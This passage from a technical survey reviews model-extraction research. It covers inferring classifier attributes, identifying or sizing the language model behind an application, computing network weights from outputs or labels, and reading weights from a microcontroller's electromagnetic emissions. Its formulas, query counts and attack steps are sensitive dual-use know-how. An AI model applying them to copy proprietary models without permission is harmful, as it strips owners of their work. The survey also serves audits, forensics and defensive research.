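| Sketches | 43.3 | 44.5 | 51.5 | 19 |
| MNIST | 50.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 | 23 |
| EMNIST | 50.1 | 52.3 | 56.9 | 28 |
| DIDA | 45.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 | 18 |
| USPS | 44.2 | 45.4 | 48.0 | 14 |

DREAM had the highest average every time, beating the kennen variant by between 2.8 and 8.2 points. But these scores are low compared with the roughly 59 that kennen-o reached on the rescaled scale, for a similar list of attributes, when it had the target's data. DREAM's best results were for MNIST and EMNIST, probably because both come from handwriting that NIST collected, so the attacker's data included a dataset closely related to the target's.

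The averages also hide large differences between attributes. DREAM detected batch normalisation in the EMNIST networks 91.0% of the time, against 50% by chance. For the number of layers of either kind, where chance is 33.3%, its accuracy never exceeded 44.6%.

Training more networks may not help much. DREAM's accuracy on PACS showed no steady gain between 1,000 and 5,000 networks, although kennen was still improving at 5,000. In another test, no target shared its full combination of attributes with a training network. Accuracy on the photograph networks fell only from 52.4% to 51.5%, so recognising targets with the same attributes as a training network cannot explain much of the result. On vision transformers, a newer type of image network, DREAM scored 47.2% and the kennen variant 42.1%, with chance at 27.9%.

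Even unreliable predictions of a classifier's attributes may help in copying it. The researchers tried to copy an MNIST classifier with MAZE, an extraction method that needs no training data. The copy was 45.9% accurate with a random architecture, 62.8% with the one DREAM inferred and 68.5% with the target's own. They report this for only one target, so the random architecture may have been an unusually poor choice.

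### What the attacker still has to know

DREAM requires the attacker to know the target's labels and find images for at least some of them in several styles, which is a weaker requirement than having the target's training data. A partial overlap in labels can be enough. Leaving dogs and elephants out of the attacker's data lowered accuracy on the sketch networks from 51.5% to 50.0%. On targets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy was 54.6%, although only five of the datasets' 110 combined classes matched the attacker's images. That is higher than in any of the PACS tests above, and the paper does not explain why.

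All the tests have some overlap, however. An attacker also couldn't collect images for labels that mean nothing to an outsider, such as a factory's internal fault codes. As with kennen, the attacker needs full probabilities and a rough idea of the target's design. The researchers estimate that training 13,000 networks takes about 45 days on one graphics processor. The attacker can reuse those networks against other targets with similar labels, while kennen would need a new collection whenever the training data changed.

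### Naming the language model behind an application

Recent work has mostly turned to large language models. Many companies build chatbots on another firm's model without naming it. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) used an application's replies to eight questions to identify which of 42 known models it ran on.

Asking a model for its name is unreliable. Several of the models wrongly answered "ChatGPT", typically because their training data included text from OpenAI's models. But a false answer can still be distinctive, as can the wording of a refusal or the response to a question in mixed languages. LLMmap turns each question and reply into a list of numbers, and a small neural network predicts the model from them.

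Here the application varies, because its developer may give the model hidden instructions, supply it with documents or make its replies more random. Pasquini and colleagues therefore simulated many applications for each model and tested LLMmap on settings they had not used in training. Average accuracy was 95.3% with eight questions and about 90% with three. Accuracy was lowest for Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mainly because LLMmap confused it with closely related models, such as a version that another company had trained further.

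A second version of LLMmap compares an application's replies with a database of signatures, so users can add a new model without retraining the network. It was 91% accurate for models it had trained on and 81% for models that were only in the database. A separate test of whether a model was missing from the database had an accuracy of about 82%.

If an attacker can name a published model, rather than only infer its attributes, they can look up its architecture and, if the model is open, download its weights. Naming also avoids the data-shift problem, since the reference replies come from the model being identified, whatever its training data was. But it doesn't work when the target is new or private. Attribute prediction can still describe such a model, though less precisely and only in terms chosen beforehand. Li (2026) makes the same point in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, noting that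 LLMmap cannot estimate the size of an unknown model.

### Estimating the size of an unknown language model

Li's own method estimates a model's parameter count from how well it answers questions about obscure facts. A model has to store facts such as the founding year of a minor museum because it cannot work them out by reasoning, and earlier research suggests that a parameter holds only about two to four bits of such knowledge. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and fitted a line relating accuracy to the logarithm of parameter count for 93 open models. When Li left each model out in turn and predicted its size from the rest, 72% of predictions were within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. The method underestimates the size of models that refuse to answer.

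Unknown training data is a problem here too, because a model might know few of these facts simply because it never read them. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gets around this by choosing texts that almost every language model has read, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the Bible. The method asks for the next word at many points in 37 such texts and combines the accuracies into a single score $z$. A curve fitted to 19 open models then gives the size in billions of parameters:

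$$\hat\theta(z) = 41.18\, e^{0.62 z}$$

When Nikolić left out each of the 19 models in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. These were all dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so Nikolić gives only a lower bound for them. The bound was correct for all 16 open mixtures tested, but ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, it was 433 billion parameters, which outsiders cannot check. The method would also underestimate the size of a model whose developer had deliberately made it forget famous books.

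In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) infer a language model's width from a mathematical property that doesn't depend on the training data. The model's last layer computes $\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}$, where $\mathbf{h}$ is a list of $d$ internal values, $\mathbf{W}$ is a fixed matrix and $\mathbf{z}$ holds a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores can vary in at most $d$ independent directions, however many prompts the attacker sends, so counting the directions reveals the width, $d$. Earlier attacks did this through options that providers have since restricted. Ellis and colleagues used only the log-probability of each token the model produced.

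Ellis and colleagues then estimated the number of layers from how response time grew with prompt length, and the parameter count from the width and depth together. Across 32 open models, the average error for width was 23%. For depth and parameter count, it was about 53% in models with at least 3 billion parameters, given an accurate width. The attack typically needed about 400 billion tokens per target, which would be very expensive at commercial prices. The timing estimates also depend on calibration with similar serving software, and the researchers did not test them across varied commercial systems.

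### Audits, unlicensed copies and forensics

The same techniques can have legitimate uses. Pasquini and colleagues intend LLMmap for security teams testing applications with the owner's permission, and they ran it only on applications they had simulated. Customers could also check whether they are getting the model they pay for. In an audit that Li cites, 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's published weights.

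Such checks may fail if the provider is dishonest. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) examines a method that compares two services by how many tokens each reports for the same text, and notes that a malicious intermediary could rewrite the counts. Sometimes an investigator cannot choose the inputs because the model works inside a larger product. For these cases, *Invisible Traces* (2025) combines LLMmap's questions with passive observation of a model's outputs.

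An owner who suspects theft has an easier task than someone identifying a model from scratch because, as Maho and colleagues point out, the owner already has a candidate and only needs to test whether it is the black-box model. For language models, Li offers shared wrong answers about rare facts as one kind of evidence. There are many ways to be wrong, so two models that give the same wrong answers probably share weights or a training history.

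An auditor may also want to know what a model learned from. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* describes an experiment with 100 versions of a small language model, half of which had received extra training on data that included politics and government. A classifier could tell the two groups apart from their answers, and did so much better with questions about politics than with unrelated ones. The choice of images had hardly mattered for kennen-o, but here the choice of questions mattered a great deal. The paper's theory explains why through the bound

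$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{r} \rho_\ell^{\,m}$$

where $r$ is the number of independent ways in which the models' answers differ, $\rho_\ell$ is the probability that a random question reveals nothing about difference $\ell$, and $m$ is the number of questions. Given enough labelled models, the probability that the answers support nothing better than guessing is at most this sum plus a small remainder. If 90% of questions are uninformative about a single difference, 10 questions leave a bound of about 35% and 50 leave about 0.5%. The same approach was tested on finding hidden instructions to persuade users and on finding systems with access to restricted documents.

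Investigators can learn about a model they cannot query by analyzing adversarial examples made with it. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) used seven attack methods to make adversarial examples against 135 image classifiers, then trained a network to predict four attributes of the classifier behind each example: its architecture family, kernel size, activation function and the share of weights removed to make it smaller. In a transfer attack, the predictions describe the attacker's surrogate model, which could help investigators identify the attacker's tools.

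## Computing exact parameters from outputs

Attribute prediction recovers no weights, and even the best copies that Jagielski and colleagues trained disagreed with their target on more than 6% of test images. Another approach is to calculate the weights from the outputs, much as Tramèr and colleagues solved equations for logistic regression. For some small networks, this recovers the weights almost to the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

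### The weights as a secret key

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, argued that extracting a network is a codebreaking problem. A block cipher, a common type of encryption algorithm, scrambles a message in repeated rounds that alternate between linear and non-linear operations. The non-linear operations are public and the key is secret. A ReLU network similarly alternates between linear layers, whose weights are secret, and the ReLU function, which is public. Someone who can send the network any input is like a codebreaker who can have any message encrypted and study the result.

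Cryptographers spent decades learning to design ciphers that withstand this kind of attack. Neural network designers aim for accuracy and usually don't consider such attacks, so Carlini and colleagues thought it would be very surprising if networks resisted them.

ReLU networks also have a weakness that good ciphers lack. A small enough change to the input changes the output in exact proportion, whereas changing one bit of a cipher's message changes the result unpredictably. Each neuron either passes its value on or outputs zero, and as long as no neuron switches between the two, the whole network behaves as a single linear function. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of flat pieces and bends only where a neuron switches. An input at which a neuron is about to switch is called a critical point.

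### What a bend reveals

Take a network with one input and one hidden neuron:

$$f(x) = 2\cdot\max(0,\; 3x - 6) + 1$$

An outsider who queries the network at 0, 1, 3 and 4 gets 1, 1, 7 and 13. The first two points lie on a flat line and the last two on a line with slope 6. The lines meet at $x = 2$, so the outsider now knows that a neuron switches there and that the slope changes by 6.

This isn't enough to find the numbers 2, 3 and −6. The slope change is the product of the weight going into the neuron and the weight coming out, and many pairs of numbers have the product 6. For example,

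$$6\cdot\max(0,\; x - 2) + 1$$

is the same function, so the attacker can only hope for functional equivalence.

With more inputs, the same measurement gives the ratios between a neuron's weights. Suppose a first-layer neuron computes $w \cdot x + b$ from the pixels of an image. At one of its critical points, the attacker measures how much the slope changes in the direction of pixel $i$, and then in the direction of pixel $k$. Both changes contain the same unknown factor $c$, which is the effect of everything that comes after the neuron, and it cancels:

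$$\frac{|c\, w_i|}{|c\, w_k|} = \left|\frac{w_i}{w_k}\right|$$

Changing both pixels together shows whether their weights have the same sign, because effects of the same sign add up instead of partly cancelling. Repeating this for all the pixels gives the neuron's signature, which is the list of its weights up to a common factor. The position of the critical point then gives the bias, up to the same factor.

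The size of the common factor doesn't matter, for the reason the example shows. Its sign does, because it determines on which side of the bend the neuron is on. The bend alone does not reveal this. The graph of $f$ is also the graph of

$$6\cdot\max(0,\; 2 - x) + 6x - 11$$

where the neuron is on to the left of 2 and the rest of the network supplies $6x - 11$. The attacker has to settle the question before moving to the next layer, because that layer receives the neuron's output.

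Once the attacker knows the first layer completely, they can calculate its output for any input and treat the rest as a smaller network. Carlini and colleagues call this peeling off a layer. Deeper layers are harder to recover, partly because the attacker can set the pixels freely but not the values that reach the second layer, which are never negative. For a typical input, about half the neurons in a layer are off, and the attacker learns nothing about the weights leading out of those neurons, so they have to piece each signature together from several critical points. Rounding errors also grow from layer to layer. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, an error of about one part in a million in the first layer grew to one in ten thousand in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. They avoided this by refining each layer before starting the next.

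### Few queries, but too many signs

Carlini and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the architecture, could submit any numbers as input, and received the network's single raw output, calculated with 64-bit precision. All the networks were fully connected. They recovered every parameter of the following networks, up to the unavoidable rescaling and reordering:

| Inputs | Neurons in each hidden layer | Parameters | Queries |
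|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 32 | 25,120 | 600,000 |
| 784 | 128 | 100,480 | 3.0 million |
| 80 | 40, 20 | 4,020 | 370,000 |
| 40 | 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 230,000 |

Recovering the largest network took under an hour and about 30 queries per parameter. The copy's outputs differed from the target's by at most about 0.00000004, making it far more precise than any copy made by training. But nearly all of the network's parameters are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover.

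The number of queries grows polynomially with the number of neurons, meaning no faster than some fixed power of it, but the computing time can grow exponentially because of the signs. If the layers narrow enough from input to output, the attacker can work out the signs one at a time. Otherwise, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs in a layer, and each extra neuron doubles the number of combinations. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million combinations, while a layer of 256 has $2^{256}$, too many for any computer to try.

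In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) determine each sign separately with a method they call the neuron wiggle. They start at a critical point of the neuron and nudge the input in a direction chosen to affect that neuron much more than the others. The nudge changes the output through the neuron on the side where it is on, but the neuron blocks the nudge on the side where it is off, so comparing nudges in opposite directions indicates the sign. Other neurons sometimes mask the effect, so the researchers repeat the comparison at 200 critical points and take the majority result. They use faster algebraic methods for the first two hidden layers and the last one.

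They tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. The wiggle took about four minutes to find each sign. They estimated that a computer with 256 cores, processing the neurons in each layer in parallel, would need about 32 minutes for the whole network. They reported that the algebraic methods needed fewer than 300 queries per layer, but gave no total query count for the wiggle.

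Canales-Martínez and colleagues recovered the 2,048 signs but did not extract the full million-parameter network. They took the signatures as given, assuming that the 2020 method could supply them.

### Putting the two steps together

Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, combined the two steps in one program and found that the bottleneck was now finding the signatures, not the signs, as had been assumed. Finding the signs took as little as 0.002% of the total time for larger networks. They extracted an MNIST network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes. On a network with eight hidden layers of only 16 neurons each, however, they found 6 of the 16 signatures in the fourth layer and none in the eighth after 36 hours.

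They also found that real training data makes a network harder to extract. Extracting the second layer of a network with 64 neurons per layer took 135 seconds when the network was trained on random numbers and 4,650 seconds when it was trained on MNIST. In networks trained on images, many neurons are rarely on, so inputs that switch them are hard to find. According to Foerster and colleagues, all the networks in the 2020 experiments were trained on random data, although Carlini and colleagues describe their largest network as a digit classifier. The 2020 results may therefore make extraction look easier than it is for a useful model.

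Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) explained in *Navigating the Deep* why the signature step failed in deep networks. One reason is that the attacker's equations may not contain enough information to determine the weights, in which case solving them gives a wrong answer. The other is that a critical point from a deeper layer can be mistaken for one from the layer under attack. They found ways to gather more varied equations and filter out the misleading points. They also made sign recovery more reliable by combining the wiggle with one of the algebraic methods. In a test on the earlier CIFAR-10 architecture with a limited number of critical points, the wiggle alone got 15 signs wrong, while the combination got them all right. This test too assumed that the signatures were known.

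With these changes, Liu and colleagues carried out the whole attack on trained networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, using only inputs and raw outputs. The MNIST network, with about 6,800 parameters, took 1 hour 47 minutes and about 300 million queries on a desktop processor. The CIFAR-10 network, with about 25,000 parameters, took 19.5 hours and about 930 million queries. The MNIST attack used more than 40,000 queries per parameter, so extracting a deep network takes a very large number of queries even when its layers are tiny.

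Liu and colleagues recovered 99.7% of the weights that can affect the MNIST network's output and 99.9% for the CIFAR-10 network. These figures mostly reflect recovery of the first layer, which contains more than nine-tenths of the weights. In the last four hidden layers of the MNIST network, the share was between 85% and 93%. A better measure is what they call coverage, the proportion of inputs for which no missing weight affects the output. Coverage was about 75% for MNIST and 73% for CIFAR-10, and on roughly those proportions of inputs the copies' outputs were accurate to within 0.04%. But they drew the inputs at random, with every pixel between −1,000 and 1,000. Real images are a tiny part of that range, so coverage does not measure how often the copy would be right about a handwritten digit.

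The attack on a third network, with 16 neurons per layer, stopped at the seventh hidden layer, where it recovered only 12 of the 16 signatures, and those too imprecisely to determine the signs. Rounding errors remain the main obstacle to going deeper. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) also identifies finite precision as a problem for existing techniques, and looks for more information in networks that output several numbers at once, as many do.

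### Working from labels alone

All of these attacks measure slopes, so they need numerical outputs. If the service returns only a label such as "dog" or "car", almost every small change to the input leaves the answer unchanged, and the attacker can't detect the bends. Carlini and colleagues suggested in 2020 that returning only the label would defeat their attack.

Even when a classifier returns only labels, an attacker can learn about its weights from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The attacker can find a point on the boundary by binary search along the line between an image labeled "dog" and one labeled "car". Within each region where the network is linear, the boundary is flat, and its orientation depends on the weights of the active neurons.

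*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the first attack that recovers all the parameters from hard labels. It works only on networks that choose between two classes. The attack collects many boundary points, works out the tilt of the boundary at each, and searches for a combination of points from which it can calculate the weights. For one network with 100,489 parameters, this took about 107 million queries and several hours on a single processor core. The copy gave the same label as the target on all of a million random inputs.

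The parameter count gives the wrong impression here, because the network had 25,120 inputs and just four hidden neurons. It was also untrained, with weights chosen at random. The trained networks that Chen and colleagues attacked, on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, had two hidden neurons. They could not go much further because the attack requires on the order of

$$n \cdot 2^{\,n^2 + n + k}$$

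steps for $n$ hidden neurons in $k$ layers. Ten neurons in two layers would already take around $10^{34}$. Later papers credit the attack with a polynomial number of queries, but Chen and colleagues' own estimate of the queries contains the factor $2^n$, which is exponential.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) found a way to use critical points again. The decision boundary is flat within each linear piece but usually bends where it passes into the next, so a bend marks an input at which some neuron switches. The attacker cannot see most critical points, but can find those on the boundary by following it until it bends. With enough of these points, the attacker can recover a neuron's signature.

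To find the signs, the attacker starts at such a bend and follows the boundary in two opposite directions. On the side where the neuron is on, its value affects later layers, so the boundary tends to bend again sooner because of a neuron in one of those layers. One bend gives only weak evidence, so the method combines evidence from 100 to 1,000 bends.

The 2024 paper reported extracting a CIFAR-10 classifier with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, a fourth of 64, and 935,370 parameters. It reported that the number of queries and the computing time were both polynomial in the number of neurons, whereas the attack of Chen and colleagues would have needed around $2^{256}$ steps. But the extraction used more than labels. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that, for trained networks, the sign step ran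 as a white-box test. The program calculated the direction of the boundary from the network's real weights and checked inside the network when neurons switched. An attacker would have to estimate both from labels, with errors. A later version of the 2024 paper adds a full black-box demonstration, but on an artificial network whose weights did not come from training.

### Neurons that almost never switch

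An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), questions whether the attack is polynomial, because the attack assumes that a switching point can be found for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries. This assumption is plausible if each neuron is on for about half of all inputs, but it fails if a neuron is almost always on or off.

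A neuron can get stuck on or off. The values entering the second layer have been through ReLU, so none are negative. A second-layer neuron with only positive weights and a positive bias is therefore on for every input and never produces a bend. Ito and colleagues tested trained networks with high accuracy and found neurons that stayed on or off through a very large number of queries. In deeper layers, the number of queries needed to see some neurons switch grew exponentially.

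An attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, since it contributes nothing to the output, but one that is always on passes a changing value to the next layer, and an attacker who leaves it out will get that layer wrong. Earlier researchers had noticed always-on neurons but thought them unimportant. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found none in their trained network, and the 2024 hard-label paper describes them as rare. For raw outputs, Liu and colleagues argued that the attacker can absorb their effect when recovering the final layer. Ito and colleagues reply that with hard labels, a single always-on neuron can stop the attack before it reaches the final layer.

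Cross-layer extraction handles neurons that are always on by using the fact that they act as linear functions. The attacker doesn't need to see such a neuron switch, because its effect is present in the signatures of neurons in the next layer, whose switching points are easier to find. The attacker uses these signatures to reconstruct the missing contribution. The resulting network matches the target as long as the always-on neurons stay on, and the chance that a random input will switch one off is exponentially small.

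The objection seems right about the original claim. Foerster and colleagues had independently found that neurons in image classifiers rarely switch, and Liu and colleagues found weights that they could not recover however many critical points they collected. Whether extraction is polynomial therefore depends on how often a network's neurons switch, and training can make switching very rare. The remedy avoids an exponential amount of work by allowing the copy to be wrong on extremely rare inputs, which would make little difference to most attackers.

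Ito and colleagues' 2026 attack combines cross-layer extraction with a new way to find signs. At each bend, the decision boundary has one direction where the neuron is on and another where it is off. The attacker compares both directions with the neuron's signature. The match varies more from bend to bend on the side where the neuron is on, so the attacker can identify that side from about 50 bends. The attacker has usually already collected these while finding the signature, so this step often needs no further queries. On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the method got 506 of 510 signs right in the second to fifth layers, excluding stuck neurons.

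Ito and colleagues then extracted whole networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST from hard labels alone, the first time this had been done for deep networks with trained weights. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, far smaller than the CIFAR-10 classifier of 2024. They recovered every neuron except those that were always or almost always off. On 100,000 inputs of random noise, each copy gave the same label as its target more than 98% of the time. The trained copies of Jagielski and colleagues matched their targets only about 60% of the time on noise, although the networks and noise were different.

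### When the architecture is also unknown

Nearly all of these attacks require the attacker to know the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that the attack can also reveal these numbers. The attacker guesses that a layer has one neuron, runs part of the extraction, and increases the guess by one until the results fit.

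The attacker can detect a wrong guess about a layer's size. If a layer has 10 neurons and the attacker assumes 12, the weights calculated for the next layer end in two zeros, one for each neuron that doesn't exist. The sign step provides another check by comparing the output at one input with the output at two others. Exactly one of the two pairs matches if the guess is right, and neither matches if it is too low. To know when to stop, the attacker checks whether the weights between the current layer and the output stay the same for different inputs, which happens only in the last hidden layer.

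Shen and colleagues recovered both the architecture and parameters of a range of networks with several hidden layers, including some in which a layer is wider than its input. The attacker counts the neurons directly instead of first training thousands of other networks, as kennen requires, but needs raw outputs and must know that the target is a fully connected ReLU network. Nobody has yet shown that an attacker can extract a trained deep network from hard labels without knowing its architecture.

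### Distance from a commercial classifier

A smooth activation function such as the sigmoid never bends sharply, so it has no critical points for these methods to find. Variants of ReLU do have them. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) studies PReLU, which multiplies negative values by a learned number instead of replacing them with zero. Its attacks recovered equivalent networks from raw outputs, from the full list of probabilities, and even from only the top few probabilities, but recovery from hard labels remained unsolved.

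Such variants may even be easier to extract, because their neurons never output a constant zero and so never completely hide what comes before them. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) compared ReLU with Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values by a fixed factor. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network, they recovered between 51 and 57 neurons with Leaky ReLU and none with ordinary ReLU. However, their extraction program had access to the target's gradients, internal values and parameters, so the comparison does not measure what an outsider could do.

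Most image classifiers also use convolutional layers. Canales-Martínez and colleagues say that their attack applies to these without modification, because a convolution is a special case of a fully connected layer in which many weights are zero or equal to each other. This is mathematically true, but they experimented only on fully connected networks. They list transformers and text-input models as open problems. Text is discrete, so the attacker cannot make the tiny input changes that all these methods depend on.

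Even with a suitable network, the attack places unusual demands on the service. The service has to accept any numbers as input, including pixel values that no camera could produce, whereas a service that takes ordinary image files rounds each pixel to one of 256 levels. It also has to calculate with 64-bit precision, while many deployed networks use 32 bits or fewer to save time and memory. Finally, it has to answer a very large number of queries. At about nine queries a second, the rate at which Tramèr and colleagues queried Amazon's service, the 300 million queries for Liu and colleagues' small MNIST network would take about a year, even if the provider set no limit. An attacker who has the device may also be able to use side-channel measurements, which *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) combines with hard-label extraction.

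## Reading weights from a microcontroller's electromagnetic signal

An attacker who holds the device can infer the weights from its electromagnetic emission instead of from the network's outputs. To classify an image, the chip fetches weights from memory and multiplies them by the inputs, and each multiplication slightly changes the emission. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) used this emission to recover a network's architecture and weights, with methods that Kocher and others had developed for extracting encryption keys.

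They attacked networks running on microcontrollers, which are small, cheap computers on a single chip. They developed the attack on an 8-bit chip, the ATmega328P, because its signal is clean, and then moved to a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. Similar chips run fitness trackers, smart home devices and hardware wallets for cryptocurrency. An earlier version of the paper, *CSI Neural Network* (2018), covered only fully connected networks. It also described how someone who already knows the network can recover a private input from a single trace. The 2019 version left this out and added a convolutional network.

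### What the attacker needs

The attacker must have the device, perhaps by buying it legally, and must know the inputs. Batina and colleagues fed the network random numbers and recorded a trace for each input. Their attacker does not know the architecture or the training data and cannot see intermediate values in the computation. They assumed that the manufacturer had blocked anyone from reading the program and weights directly from memory.

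They also assumed that the device had no countermeasures against side-channel attacks, such as masking or shuffling. This was realistic in 2019, when they knew of no public neural network implementation with such countermeasures. They opened the chip's packaging to get a better signal, but argued that a better antenna would make this unnecessary. In *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters*, Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) attacked a more powerful microcontroller without opening its packaging.

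The attack also works on networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, because it does not depend on the bends in a ReLU network's output.

### What timing and visible patterns reveal

A neuron's weighted sum and its activation function look different on a microcontroller's electromagnetic trace, so an attacker can measure how long the function takes. Batina and colleagues measured the running time, in nanoseconds, of four common activation functions on the 8-bit chip, timing each one 2,000 times with random inputs between −2 and 2.

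| Activation function | Mean | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5,975 | 5,879 | 6,069 |
| Tanh | 184,864 | 51,909 | 210,663 |
| Sigmoid | 189,144 | 152,155 | 222,102 |
| Softmax | 813,712 | 724,366 | 877,194 |

ReLU is fast because the chip only has to check whether a number is negative. The other three need exponentials and division, which take much longer, and the time depends on the input. ReLU and softmax are therefore easy to recognise.

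Sigmoid and tanh are harder to tell apart because their mean times differ by only about 2% and their ranges overlap. A time of 100,000 nanoseconds would suggest tanh, but a time of 190,000 could come from either. Batina and colleagues suggest comparing times across many inputs, because tanh's timing pattern is more symmetric between positive and negative values. The attacker must first recover the neuron's weights, which determine the input to the function. Horváth and colleagues agree that timing does not easily separate the two, but report that later researchers distinguished them by power consumption.

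The same traces show the number of neurons, because each neuron appears as a run of multiplications followed by an activation function. Batina and colleagues could count the neurons by eye in three small networks, the largest with hidden layers of 6, 5 and 5 neurons. They could not reliably see where one layer ended and the next began, because every layer repeats the same two operations.

To find the boundaries between layers, they checked where each neuron's inputs came from. A neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies its weights by the network's inputs, while a neuron in the second multiplies them by the first layer's outputs. They tried to recover each neuron's weights under both assumptions and kept the assumption that fitted the traces better. Measuring the fit requires a leakage model and correlation analysis.

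### Finding a weight by counting ones

A leakage model is an assumed rule linking the data a chip processes to the signal it emits. Batina and colleagues used the Hamming-weight model, in which the signal grows with the number of ones in the data's binary form. For example, 15 is 1111 in binary and has a Hamming weight of 4, while 8 is 1000 and has a weight of 1.

The model is based on the physics of the data bus, the wires that carry numbers between the processor and memory. The microcontroller resets these wires to zero before each instruction. Loading a number then switches one wire for every 1 in its binary form, and each switch uses a little energy. On a chip that leaves the previous number on the wires, the energy depends instead on the number of bits that change, called the Hamming distance. Méndez Real and Salvador list the attack's reliance on this reset as a limitation because the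 reset is a feature of microcontrollers. Researchers who later attacked graphics processors used the Hamming distance.

Many numbers have the same count of ones in binary, so a single count does not identify a product. The attacker has to compare the counts for different inputs. Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight of 3 by the known inputs 1, 2, 3 and 5. The products are 3, 6, 9 and 15, or 11, 110, 1001 and 1111 in binary. They contain 2, 2, 2 and 4 ones, so the attacker sees three equal signals and a stronger one.

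For each possible weight, the attacker works out the four products, counts their ones, and compares the counts with the signals using the Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(t_i - \bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2 \, \sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the number of ones that the guess predicts for input $i$, $t_i$ is the measured signal, and $\bar h$ and $\bar t$ are their averages. The result is 1 if the signal increases exactly linearly with the prediction, and 0 if there is no linear relation. Since the formula subtracts the averages and divides by the spread, the attacker does not need to know how strong a signal each bit produces or how much constant background signal the rest of the chip adds.

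| Guess | Products | Ones in each product | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 10 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9, 15 | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4, 8, 12, 20 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 5, 10, 15, 25 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 6, 12, 18, 30 | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1.00 |

The correct guess, 3, correlates perfectly. Guesses 1 and 2 score the same because doubling a binary number only moves its digits one place to the left and adds a zero. For the same reason, 6 scores as well as 3, and no further inputs would separate them. The attacker would need other information, such as a limit on the weight's size.

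Real signals are noisy, and the attacker does not know exactly when the chip handles the product. The attacker therefore calculates the correlation for every guess at every moment of the trace. With enough traces the noise averages out, and the correct guess should produce the highest peak.

### Weights with decimal places

Network weights are usually not whole numbers. The networks on the 8-bit chip stored theirs in the standard 32-bit floating-point format, which represents a number as

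$$(-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times 1.m$$

where $s$ is one sign bit, $E$ is an 8-bit exponent and $m$ is a 23-bit binary fraction called the mantissa. Doubling a weight changes the exponent but not the mantissa. For example, 3 is $2^1 \times 1.5$ and 6 is $2^2 \times 1.5$. An attacker who has recovered only the mantissa is therefore left with several candidates, as in the toy example, but can use the sign and exponent bits to choose among them.

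A 32-bit weight can have more than four billion possible bit patterns. In their main weight experiment, Batina and colleagues reduced the search by assuming the weight lay between −5 and 5 and testing values 0.01 apart. This left 1,000 candidates, or 500 while they ignored the sign. The 8-bit chip also made the task easier because it stored each 32-bit product as four separate bytes, which an attacker could analyse one at a time. With 1,000 traces per case, the team reported recovering weights to within 0.01, although the correlations were fairly low.

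The researchers also tried searching directly for the first seven bits of the mantissa. In one trial, the true weight was 0.89 and the best-scoring candidate was 0.890625, the closest number to it that a seven-bit mantissa can represent. They counted this as a success because a slightly wrong weight is still useful, unlike a slightly wrong encryption key.

### The recovered copies

As in the attacks that use only outputs, the attacker recovers a complete network one layer at a time, starting with the first. The attacker can use the same traces for several layers. Batina and colleagues say the effort grows in proportion to the size of the network, which would be a great advantage over some of the output-only attacks.

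They reported results for three networks on the 32-bit Cortex-M3:

| Network | Task | Original accuracy (%) | Copy's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons | Analysing power traces from an encryption device | 60.9 | 60.87 |
| Fully connected, four hidden layers of 200 neurons | MNIST digits | 98.16 | 98.15 |
| Convolutional, with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer | CIFAR-10 photographs | 78.47 | 78.11 |

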